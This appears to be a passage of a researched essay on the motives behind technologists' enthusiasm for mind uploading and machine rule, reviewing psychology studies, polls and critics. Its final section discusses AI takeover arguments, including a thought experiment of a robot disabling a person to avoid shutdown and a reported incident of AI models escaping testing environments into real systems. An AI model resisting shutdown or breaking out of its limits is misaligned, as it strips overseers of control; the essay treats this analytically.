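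*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants. The participants were Americans recruited online, visitors to a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, and members of Finnish student associations. In all four studies, science fiction enthusiasts approved of uploading more than others did. People who cared about moral purity, which includes chastity and decency, approved less. In the two studies that measured it, people more easily disgusted by sexual matters also approved less. Religious Americans disapproved more than other Americans, but among the Finns religion made no separate difference once the researchers accounted for moral values. Approval did not depend on whether the scientist being uploaded moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

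Only one of the four studies measured fear of death, in 221 library visitors. Participants rated seven statements, such as "I fear dying a painful death", from 1 to 7. Each extra point of anxiety was associated with about 0.15 points more approval of uploading. When the researchers controlled for sexual disgust, the estimate fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Each extra point of enthusiasm for science fiction was associated with about 0.3 points more approval. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists anxiety about death among its findings without mentioning the weaker result after controlling for sexual disgust, and the group's later papers repeat the claim.

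In the same study, the researchers reported that people who condemn suicide approve more of uploading, and took this as a sign that participants saw it as a way of extending life. But they also describe high scores on their suicide scale as meaning acceptance of suicide. If that description is right, people who condemn suicide approve less of uploading, and the result does not safely support the researchers' interpretation.

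*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the theory's main prediction by asking 1,007 English-speaking adults what happens to the conscious personality at death. On a seven-point scale, approval of uploading averaged 4.58 among those who thought the personality ceases for good, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among those who expected it to survive, which is the order the theory predicts. The gap between the first group and the last is two-thirds of a point, which means that many believers in survival must have approved more than many non-believers did.

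People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. The correlation was −0.19, which means the two measures share about 4% of their variation. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who feel this way already expect to leave a legacy, so they have less use for immortality in a computer.

The researchers also see a difficulty with this explanation. Believers in an afterlife may have no use for uploading, but that gives them no reason to call it wrong, just as people with good eyesight have no reason to condemn those who wear glasses. Believers may condemn uploading because they think it resembles suicide or usurps God's authority over life and death. The results fit this moral explanation at least as well as they fit terror management theory. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning it was not registered in advance, and the paper reports no measure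 of fear of death.

*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) had already used data from the same 1,007 people to test a worry among AI safety researchers that uploading might appeal most to callous people who would use it to dominate others. Approval rose slightly with Machiavellianism, or calculating and manipulative self-interest (a correlation of 0.18), and somewhat more with willingness to sacrifice one person to save several (0.26). The strongest correlation was with sexual disgust, with approval falling as disgust rose (−0.32).

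These results suggest motives other than fear, such as a desire for power, but the evidence for Machiavellianism is not strong. The researchers had predicted a link between psychopathy and approval. When that link proved fragile, they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism in the model and got a better fit. Because they made this change after seeing the data, the result needs to be confirmed with new participants. A correlation of 0.18 is also too weak to support more than very limited conclusions about any one person who likes the idea of uploading.

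A smaller Austrian study did not find the same pattern. In *Human enhancement and personality*, Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer (2022) asked 199 people, mostly students, to write down what would follow if people could take drugs that change personality, stimulate the brain to raise intelligence, choose or alter a child's genes before birth, or upload the brain to become immortal. Independent raters scored how positive each answer was. Machiavellian participants were no more positive about uploading than anyone else (0.01). Participants high in openness, a trait that covers curiosity and imagination, were slightly more negative about it (−0.17).

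Because the task asked for consequences, more open people may have imagined more things that could go wrong, even though openness might be expected to attract people to transhumanism. In each of the four scenarios, personality explained at most 8% of the variation in how positive people were.

### Cryonics and the wish to see the future

Companies already sell cryonics, so interest in it is a better guide to what people want for themselves than moral approval of a scientist in a story. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, analysed answers from 1,478 Americans recruited through Craigslist. In one question, respondents said how far they agreed that cryopreservation was exciting and that they intended to look into it further. The table shows how agreement correlated with attitudes to death.

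| Attitude | Correlation with interest in cryopreservation |
|---|---|
| Death frightens me | 0.03 |
| I wish to see what the future will be like | 0.16 |
| I would like to stay young for another century, or live indefinitely | 0.22 |
| Death is natural, or science can never prevent it | −0.24 |
| Belief in an afterlife | −0.09 |

Gillett and colleagues found that fear of death was almost unrelated to interest in cryopreservation, while people who wished to see the future were somewhat more interested. They had expected people who do not believe in an afterlife to want cryopreservation more, but concluded that they did not want it significantly more. People who feared death worried more that the procedure would hurt, or that they would wake without the people they loved. Fear may therefore draw some people towards cryopreservation and put others off, which would leave little overall correlation.

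The survey measured fear crudely, by whether respondents selected "death frightens me" from a list, and only 18% did. The respondents were younger and poorer than Americans in general, and the advertisement had told them that the survey concerned "brain freezing". All three researchers worked for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject. Nearly all the respondents called themselves "tech-savvy", but that does not mean they made technology.

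Respondents could also express interest without committing to anything. Of the 6% who said they intended to have themselves cryopreserved, about four in five had taken no steps to arrange it. Gillett and colleagues put the number of living people who have made legal and financial arrangements at about 3,100.

A defender of terror management theory could answer that the survey could miss a fear of death that people's beliefs were holding off. Someone confident of revival might not feel very afraid, and so might honestly leave the box blank. The wish to see the future might itself be a more comfortable form of not wanting to die.

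If, as this answer implies, strong fear among transhumanists would support the theory but weak fear would not count against it, questionnaires about fear cannot test it. The evidence then has to come from experiments in which researchers make people think about death and see what changes.

### What reminders of death do

In the standard experiment, researchers ask some participants to write about their own death and others about a different topic, such as watching television. After a short distraction, they measure how strongly participants defend their worldview, for instance by asking them to rate people who praise or criticise their country. According to the theory, those who wrote about death should defend their worldview more strongly.

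Reason's *When Confronting Death Do Atheists Think of God?* describes earlier work by the psychologist Kenneth Vail in which reminders of death made Christians and Muslims more religious but had no such effect on atheists. Vail and Soenke found in *The Impact of Mortality Awareness on Meaning in Life Among Christians* that a reminder of death made atheists rate life as less meaningful but did not lower Christians' ratings. Thinking about death thus seems to trouble atheists without making them more religious, which could leave room for them to put their hope in technology.

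The most direct evidence for this view comes from *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues, 2017). Among less religious participants, a reminder of death lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for extending life indefinitely. Terror management theory predicts this shift in people who have little religious faith to comfort them.

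Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020), in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*, tested whether the prospect of a longer life protects atheists from the effects of being reminded of death. In one of two experiments, they presented 360 atheists with the prospect of either an afterlife or indefinite life extension through medicine. After a reminder of death, atheists in the afterlife group defended their secular worldview more strongly, while those in the life extension group did not. Laakasuo and colleagues later described this as a reduction in atheists' fear of death, but the experiment measured only how strongly atheists defended their worldview, so the reduction in fear is an inference that depends on terror management theory.

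In *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender* (2024), Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues tried to measure thoughts of death more directly. They reminded 110 American students of death and gave each an article arguing that life extension, an afterlife or teleportation was possible. The students then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Men who had read about life extension averaged 1.58 death-related words, compared with 2.65 among men who had read about an afterlife. Among women, which article they read made no significant difference.

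The important comparison is with the teleportation group, because teleportation has nothing to do with death. Men in that group averaged 2.13, and the difference from the life extension group was small enough to be chance. The apparent relief may have arisen because the article about an afterlife made men think about death more. Only 34 of the students were men. The researchers had also predicted that life extension would help less religious students most, but religiosity made no difference.

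Men tend to favour life extension more than women do. In *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*, Lifshin, Helm and colleagues attribute part of the difference to women's greater religiosity and men's greater investment in science. Many groups of technologists are made up mostly of secular men who like science, so they would probably favour life extension more than the public does, even if they feared death no more than anyone else.

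### Whether the effect is real

All these experiments depend on a brief reminder of death having a measurable effect, and that has become doubtful. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* cites as evidence for the theory a 2010 analysis by Burke and colleagues, which combined 164 studies and found an average correlation of 0.35, large for social psychology. But Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, points out that hardly any of the published effects fall below zero. Results from small studies vary a great deal by chance, so unless the true effect is large, more of them should have come out in the wrong direction. Their scarcity suggests that researchers left disappointing results unpublished.

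In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. In the original, Americans who had thought about death more strongly preferred someone who praised the United States to someone who criticised it. In the replication, thinking about death shifted preferences by 0.07 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17. Some laboratories used a procedure the original researchers had advised on and others designed their own, but neither approach reproduced the effect.

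Psychologists then argued over which participants the analysis should have included. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* presents a reanalysis under many analytic choices, most of which gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures to replicate the effect, one with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and one with 784 Americans online.

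The theory's claim that a reminder of death brings death-related thoughts to mind has held up better. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed it with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories. But the effect was stronger when they measured it immediately than after a delay, which is awkward for the theory. Its supporters usually wait before measuring because they think people first push such thoughts away and only later become more prone to them.

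None of these large projects tested attitudes to life extension, and they do not show that people are unafraid of death or that nobody takes comfort in the thought of uploading. But researchers who have long worked on the theory ran the life extension experiments, using the same kind of reminder of death on far fewer people. Until independent laboratories repeat them on a large scale, these experiments give only weak support to the claim that fear of death makes people favour life extension.

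### What a study of technologists would need to measure

Most participants in this research were students or members of the public who may never have thought about uploading before. In 2021, Laakasuo and colleagues called for their study to be repeated with people who identify as transhumanists. Cohen (2021), a doctoral thesis in religious studies, describes activists for radical life extension, who are closer to committed believers. The activists treat death as an illness that afflicts everyone, and some consider themselves immortal already because they "live in the future". This fits the idea that a belief can hold off the fear of death, but Cohen studied people who had chosen activism, and many technologists are not activists.

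Secular technologists may not all need such a belief. *A Sense of Continuity in Mortality?*, a study of science-oriented Finns, cites earlier findings that some atheists say they draw comfort or meaning from the fact that life ends.

A useful study would recruit people who build or fund computing technology and compare them with people of the same age, sex, education and religion in other professions. Otherwise, a difference due to being male or secular could look like one due to working in technology. The study would need roughly 350 technologists to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, about the size of those reported here. It would need many more to test whether fear matters most among those who expect no afterlife.

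The researchers would have to ask separately whether participants approve of uploading, whether they want it for themselves, and how likely they think it is to work. They should also record what people have done, such as signing a cryonics contract or choosing a job because of these hopes. Terror management theory predicts that people who fear death more will be more likely to want uploading, and that this link will be strongest among those who don't believe in an afterlife or lack a sense of lasting importance. If curiosity is the real motive, then among people who fear death equally, those more eager to see the future should be more likely to want uploading. If people who want uploading are also more likely to expect it to work, motivated reasoning is a possible explanation, and it could also affect whether people predict advanced AI within their own lifetimes. Separate questions about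 rule by machines would show whether the fear of death is related to that idea's appeal.

The study would also need to follow people over time, preferably from before they enter the field. People who think death is inevitable may make peace with it, but if they come to believe that a cure is forty years away, they have a new reason to fear dying too soon. So if a survey found that transhumanists fear death more than other people, their transhumanism might be causing the fear.

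## The view that they answer a wish for fair and competent rule

People often rule badly, and this explains the wish to put a machine in charge of a country more plainly than the fear of death does. Politicians take bribes, reward their friends, get tired and worry about the next election. A machine has no relatives to promote or election to win, can work all night and appears to belong to no party. If it could also predict the effects of a tax better than any minister, an engineer might see government as one more job that machines do better. Someone who has lived under a corrupt government could want such a ruler without having read any science fiction.

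If this explanation is right, the people who most distrust their human rulers should be the keenest on replacing them with machines.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

In October 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. Two months later Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar interested in logic, reviewed it in the newspaper *Le Monde*. In the last third of the review, he imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that opposes rule by computer, reprints the article.

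Dubarle notes that anti-aircraft equipment could already predict where a pilot under fire would probably fly next, and that engineers could conceive of a machine that played decent chess. He argues that governing combines prediction with choosing a move. A machine could collect figures on production and markets, allow for average human psychology and calculate how matters would probably develop. It could then choose the best response using John von Neumann's theory of games, which treats a conflict as a contest in which each player looks for the best strategy. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every contest. It could leave everyone else to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without violence. Dubarle thinks this might make up for the obvious failings of politicians, "for good or ill, who knows?"

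He then warned that it might not work, because people are hard to predict when they change the rules of the game as they play, partly in reaction to earlier results. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election as US president. Dubarle saw only two ways to make prediction stable enough. Skilled players could exploit the ignorance of the masses, or the masses could willingly leave their decisions to a privileged few. The machine would therefore work best on people who had given up governing themselves. He feared a world state that made people happy on average through deliberate injustice, and said that anyone who saw it clearly would find it worse than hell.

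Triclot notes in *La machine à gouverner* (2010) that hardly any computers existed when Dubarle wrote, and certainly none in France. Dubarle himself soon played the idea down, writing in 1950 that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it.

Wiener quoted the article at length in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954), but replied that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried instead that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use it to increase their control over everyone else. He also worried that leaders might govern by methods so narrow and so indifferent to human possibility that a machine could have designed them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this when they applied game theory to war and propaganda.

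Wiener was confident that machines could not take over because those of the 1950s were so limited, and he wrote that their weakness had saved people "so far". His warning about the users applies to stronger machines too. Even if a machine can't be bribed, the owners who choose its goals may be. In a 1980 article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint, Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, similarly wrote that governing machines make the people who hold them more effective but no wiser. He added that clumsy officials had often let people slip through the net of regulations, and that computers would tighten it.

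### What pollsters asked

In January 2019 IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults from seven European countries (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK). The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports that a quarter preferred AI to politicians. It says in one sentence that AI would make policy decisions and in another that AI would "guide" them, which could leave politicians with the final say, and it does not quote the survey question. Enthusiasm for technology can hardly explain the result, since 70% of the respondents thought that unchecked innovation could do society more harm than good. When IE University polled people again in 2021, a majority of Europeans wanted AI to replace at least some of their politicians, according to Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), an essay by a philosopher at the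 university.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that gathers public views on AI, has surveyed people around the world in rounds of about 1,000. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* combines seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes how CIP compared people's trust in AI chatbots to act in their best interests with their trust in other people and institutions. Respondents trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. In a ninth round, CIP asked 1,103 people in 69 countries what part AI should play in community decisions.

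In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analysed answers from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, surveyed in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for two possible uses of AI in politics over the next few years, from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed people in its member countries, mostly rich democracies, in 2025 and published the results in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). It listed six good outcomes of government agencies using AI and asked, "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?" It counted answers of 6 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 as confident.

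| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CIP, 2025 | Trust in AI chatbots compared with elected representatives | 58% trust chatbots more |
| CIP, ninth round | Whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% agree |
| IE University, 2019 | AI or politicians for policy decisions | About 25% prefer AI |
| CIP, ninth round | How they would most like community decisions handled | 49.7% want AI to explain the issues while they decide; 8.4% want a human to decide for them; 3.7% want AI to decide for them |
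| Pickering and colleagues | "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | Average of 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan |
| Pickering and colleagues | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Average of 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan |
| OECD, 2025 survey | Whether government use of AI will bring better-tailored services, or fair treatment | 43% confident of better services; 35% of fair treatment |

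### Why the answers differ

The 58% figure comes from a comparison, so it includes people who trust chatbots a little and politicians not at all, as well as people who admire both but admire chatbots more. People also choose their chatbot, ask it about their own affairs and can ignore its advice, so they may trust it as an adviser without wanting to obey it. CIP found that 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies, even though the companies decide how the chatbots behave.

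Many people who think a machine would decide well still do not want it to decide. In the ninth round, roughly ten times as many people thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives as wanted AI to make community decisions for them. When CIP asked people to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with a statement that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected. On this view, even a more competent machine would have no right to rule. Few respondents wanted another person to decide for them either, so their rejection of machine rule does not show that they trust politicians.

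Some of the variation comes from who answered. CIP recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of its ninth-round respondents were under 35. CIP describes its respondents as a representative sample of the globe in its 2025 index, but warns in its ninth-round report that the survey is not nationally representative. Pickering and colleagues used samples that match each country's population in age, gender and political orientation. Age matters because older people are warier. In the OECD survey, the share who expected none of the six good outcomes was 24% among people under 30, 41% among those aged 50 or over, and 35% across all ages.

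Attitudes also differ by nationality. Nearly four in five Britons completely rejected the idea of AI or robots taking decisions for politicians, while Japanese respondents were almost as willing to let AI decide as to let it help. Pickering and colleagues suggest that Japanese culture is more optimistic about machines, but they did not measure culture directly. Their suggestion resembles Geraci's argument about Shinto and Buddhism.

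Polls can ask separately about help from AI and rule by AI, but people may not keep the two apart in practice. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) cites a Polish system that recommends how to allocate resources to reduce unemployment. Officials are supposed to review its recommendations, but they question fewer than 1% of them. CIP also expects the boundary between help and rule to move. Hardly anyone in its ninth round wanted AI to decide for them, but 30.6% were comfortable letting it generate their arguments, 26.6% would let it represent those arguments, and 9.5% would send it to a meeting in their place. A community could hand over many of its decisions in steps like these without ever voting to do so.

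### Whether people want an impartial judge

Impartiality is the machine ruler's most obvious advantage over a politician. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022) tested how much people want impartiality. They asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI program did. On average, people rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 76.7% preferred the manager when the decision was about them.

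The researchers call this a paradox, but another of their findings may explain it. Participants also thought that the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". An applicant who hopes to win over the decision-maker has good reason to avoid an impartial one, just as Kalfon's citizens had reason to be glad that their officials were clumsy.

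In a second study, 369 people chose between a human with preferences about applicants' race, gender, age or class and a program that ignored those traits. The human was chosen by 63% of people when the bias favoured them and by 19% when it counted against them. When they did not know which way the bias would go, 63% chose the program. Voters are often similarly uncertain when they think about how their country should be run, because they cannot know which party will govern in twenty years. This could make an impartial ruler attractive even to people who do well under the present government.

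The preference for AI was weaker in a third study. Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine being a shop manager whom others in the trade either respected or looked down on. Of those who imagined being looked down on, 41.4% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 19.3% of those who imagined being respected. Most people chose a human interviewer even when they had reason to expect prejudice. In the second study, the researchers told participants that the program was unbiased and the human was not, but in the third they let people judge for themselves. The preference may have been weaker because people who want an impartial machine doubt that they would get one.

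These studies covered hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans, not government, and the participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake. Citizens also usually can't switch countries the way a rejected applicant can try another company.

The OECD survey suggests that people who feel they might face discrimination are less hopeful about AI than others, at least when a government runs it. Of these people, 40% expected none of the six good outcomes, compared with 35% of everyone. Claudy and colleagues had thought that people who face prejudice might be especially keen on AI. But people who fear discrimination have some reason to doubt its use by governments. In the Netherlands, an AI system used by the government led to false accusations of fraud against 26,000 families, and it singled out families with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds far more often than others.

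### Whether powerlessness makes people want a ruler

Compensatory control is the theory that people who feel powerless put more faith in outside sources of order, such as God, government or progress. It assumes that people find a random world hard to bear, and that when they feel less in control of their own lives, they can reassure themselves by believing that someone or something else is in control. A wise machine that runs the economy would provide this reassurance well, and unlike God it requires no belief in the supernatural.

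Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt tested the theory on belief in progress in *Yes we can* (2010), and Rutjens's *Start making sense* (2012) reports the four studies in full. In one of them, 155 people gave three reasons why the future was controllable or three reasons why it was not. Each then read an essay that either dismissed human progress as an illusion or criticised the Dutch railways, and rated its author from 1 to 9. Those who had argued that the future was uncontrollable gave the critic of progress an average of 4.06, compared with 5.01 from the others. The two groups rated the railway critic about the same (4.61 and 4.71), so a general dislike of critics does not explain the difference.

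In the study of airline passengers, 25 students filled in a questionnaire during a European flight and 18 others on a Dutch campus. On seven-point scales, the passengers felt less in control (3.96 versus 5.28) and believed more in progress (4.13 versus 3.41). They did not hold stronger religious beliefs, and none of the 43 students considered themselves religious. Rutjens takes this as a sign that belief in progress can do for secular people what belief in God does for others.

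A study of 43 students is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers did not randomly assign students to fly, and students on their way to a holiday may feel more hopeful about the world for that reason alone. Sitting in an aircraft might also remind people of what technology can do. Rutjens argues against this with an analysis in which the passengers' weaker sense of control accounted for their stronger belief in progress, but the result only just reached the usual significance threshold, and only on a one-sided test.

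A much larger study casts doubt on a related finding. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018) repeated a well-known experiment in which threatening people's sense of control had strengthened their belief in a God who controls the world. The preregistered replication tested 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The threat did not increase belief in such a God, and the data gave moderate to strong evidence that it had no effect. Among the Americans, though not the Dutch, people who generally felt less in control believed more in a controlling God. A lasting sense of powerlessness may therefore affect belief even if a brief threat in an experiment does not. The replication did not cover belief in progress, so the passengers' result could still be correct, but it needs a test of similar size.

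Even a firm link between powerlessness and belief in progress would not show that powerless people want a machine to rule them. An experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) comes closer to testing this. About 1,200 people in the UK read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. In some descriptions human officials did the work as they do now, and in others AI did routine parts of it, with clear benefits. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in government and their sense of having lost control, which included whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affected their lives.

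Reading about beneficial AI raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Some participants read about the same benefits along with a warning that the state would come to depend on AI, that people would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. In these groups, the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level under human officials. The share of people who felt a loss of control was 45.4% with human officials and 81.6% after the warning about dependence.

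The experiment cannot show how much of this was due to AI, because Wuttke and colleagues did not test a description of human officials whom nobody could challenge or replace. Such officials might have alarmed people just as much. The results still fit poorly with the idea that machine rule comforts the powerless, because even a helpful AI left people feeling less in control. A defender of compensatory control could point to the rise in trust and answer that people can take comfort in an order they do not control, but that comfort disappeared when people read a paragraph about the risks.

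### Anger at politicians or love of machines

Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind the 2019 IE University poll, thought the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. A survey of 703 Jewish Israelis by Gur and colleagues is a good test of this idea because it took place in April 2023, during mass protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people on the right rated their warmth towards the government at 49 on average, while those in the centre and on the left rated it at 12.

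The centre-left group supported using AI in government decisions only slightly more than the right did, even though the two groups felt very differently about the government. The averages were 3.14 and 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 6, so both groups leaned against using AI this way. Within the centre-left group, people who felt less able to influence politics were a little more supportive, as compensatory control would predict. Feelings about the government did not significantly predict support once the analysis included people's opinions of AI. The study also cannot separate distrust from ideology, because people on the left may be more open to new things. Repeating it under a left-wing government would help show which matters.

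The British results offer a partial substitute. Pickering and colleagues surveyed Britons a few months after the centre-left Labour Party took office, and this time people on the right were more favourable to AI taking decisions for politicians. Together with the Israeli results, this could mean that people warm to AI when their opponents are in power. But Britons who distrusted the government were no keener than others on AI replacing politicians, and were less keen on AI helping politicians. In Japan, people who trusted the government were slightly more favourable to both. Pickering and colleagues also cite a German study by König (2023), in which people with populist views were more sceptical of AI in politics. Populists are angrier at politicians than almost anyone, so they should have been among the supporters of machine rule if anger led people to want it.

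In the OECD survey, people who trust their government were also more hopeful about its use of AI. This is weaker evidence against the anger explanation, because the question was about AI used by government agencies. Someone who wants a machine to replace corrupt officials has no reason to welcome one that those officials would use.

Anger at politicians therefore explains some of what people tell pollsters. It makes almost any alternative look good by comparison, which helps produce figures like 58%. There is little evidence that it makes people want a machine to govern them, and even less that many people love the idea of machine rule. Most people in these surveys who welcomed AI in public life wanted it to help them or their representatives decide.

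None of the surveys or experiments singled out technologists, but familiarity with AI might make them more favourable than the public. In the UK and Japan, people who felt they knew how AI could help them were more willing to let it take decisions for politicians. In the OECD survey, about three in ten people who said they could explain AI to others expected at least five of the six good outcomes, compared with about one in ten of those unfamiliar with the term. Education might have the opposite effect, since university graduates in the UK and Japan were less willing than others to let AI replace politicians. Unlike nearly everyone in these samples, some technologists would also own the machine or set its goals, and so might expect to gain power from its rule.

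## The view that they reflect technologists' self-image and interests

Critics suspect technologists of projection, or imagining that a superintelligence would behave as they or their companies do. They also suspect self-interest, because belief in machine rule or transhumanism can bring technologists money, power or a flattering part in history. A technologist who expects to own the ruling machine, for example, has reasons to like the idea that have nothing to do with fair government. The evidence here is about technologists themselves, unlike most of the surveys and experiments on fear of death or distrust of politicians. But it consists mainly of essays, histories and news reports, and hardly anyone has measured technologists' motives.

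### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

In a short essay, "Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating" (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories of AI seizing power project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argues that it does not determine what the goal is. Some people want to dominate others because natural selection gave our species, especially its males, that desire. Computers have no such history, so a clever computer would lack the desire unless somebody built it in. Pinker finds it telling that technology's prophets never imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to rule.

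Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019). In their view, people tend to confuse being clever with wanting to be in charge because intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors win status and so have more offspring. But intelligence, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They worried more about people misusing AI, for example in weapons.

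If male psychology produced the fear of an AI takeover, men should feel it more than women. Pew Research Center surveys have found that American women are more worried about AI than men are. This is weak evidence against Pinker, because Pew asked the public about AI in general, and he was writing about technologists who fear a takeover.

People who fear a takeover mostly accept Pinker's premise that intelligence does not supply goals, and Bostrom made it a foundation of his own argument. The danger he describes arises because some means are useful for almost any goal, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Whatever its goal, a machine will usually do better with more money, computing power and information, and it will fail if somebody switches it off first. A machine that could work this out might resist its owners without any urge to dominate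 them.

In a 2019 online debate with LeCun and Zador, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose a person nearby has a 5% chance of switching it off on the way. If the robot leaves that person alone, the coffee arrives 95% of the time. If it can disable the person first, the coffee always arrives, so its best plan includes doing that. The calculation involves no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. LeCun answered that only a very stupid engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without adding safeguards.

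Their disagreement therefore depends on whether engineers can foresee what a machine must not do when it can find plans they haven't thought of. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simplified class of decision problems, the best plan for most possible goals keeps the machine's options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But the theorem assumes a perfect planner whose goal is drawn from all possible goals, and companies do not build AI that way. Turner has since warned against using the theorem to predict how real systems will behave.

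Recent events make LeCun's confidence in safeguards harder to share. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart that summer, that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. The incidents show that two leading companies failed to keep their models within limits they had set, but are not evidence that the models wish to rule.

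### Companies, cats and clever people

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks technologists project their companies onto AI, unknowingly creating "a devil in their own image". His essay "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear" (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a self-improving AI that is built to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang thinks many technologists don't because they already know start-ups that behave this way. A start-up tries to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and win a monopoly, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Chiang thinks companies, like the strawberry picker, lack insight, which is the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is still worth pursuing.

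Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog shares many readers with LessWrong, replied in 2018 that Chiang was analysing the wrong people. He argued that academics and others outside business had developed the fear, and that technology executives had mostly come to it late or, like Zuckerberg, dismissed it. The history supports him. Musk's strawberry picker is a version of a paperclip-making machine that the philosopher Bostrom described in 2003. Good was a statistician, and Butler wrote his letter a century before Silicon Valley had a computer industry.

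Chiang could still ask why the idea spread so easily among people who run companies. Part of the reason may be that it resembles how companies behave, but that familiarity can also teach people something true. Anyone who has watched a company chase a sales target until its own staff were ashamed of the results has seen an organisation do harm without malice, and how hard its members find it to stop. If Chiang is right about companies, their behaviour is a reason to take the strawberry picker more seriously. Companies, however, depend on employees who can refuse orders or resign, a protection the strawberry picker would lack.

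Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking website, attributes the mistake to technologists' pride in their own minds. In a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", he argued that people who owe their success to cleverness overrate what it can do, so they imagine that a much cleverer machine would be all-powerful. He points out that Stephen Hawking could not have used his intellect to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in 1932. He also had a brilliant roommate who spent his time lying around playing video games, which suggests that great intelligence need not come with ambition.

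Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, describes a related fault, "engineer's disease", in Kritik Bakis' interview *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025). He defines it as the belief that mastering one difficult technical field makes a person an expert in all of them. He thinks software engineers are especially prone to it because they work on systems that people designed, unlike the cell or the solar system, and the problems in those systems generally have answers.

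These examples are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could do anything it liked, especially overnight, but weaker reasons to think that people would stay in charge. One man may fail to make a cat do what he wants, but people as a whole decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. The 1932 campaign against Australia's emus failed, but settlers had already wiped out the emus of Tasmania and King Island.

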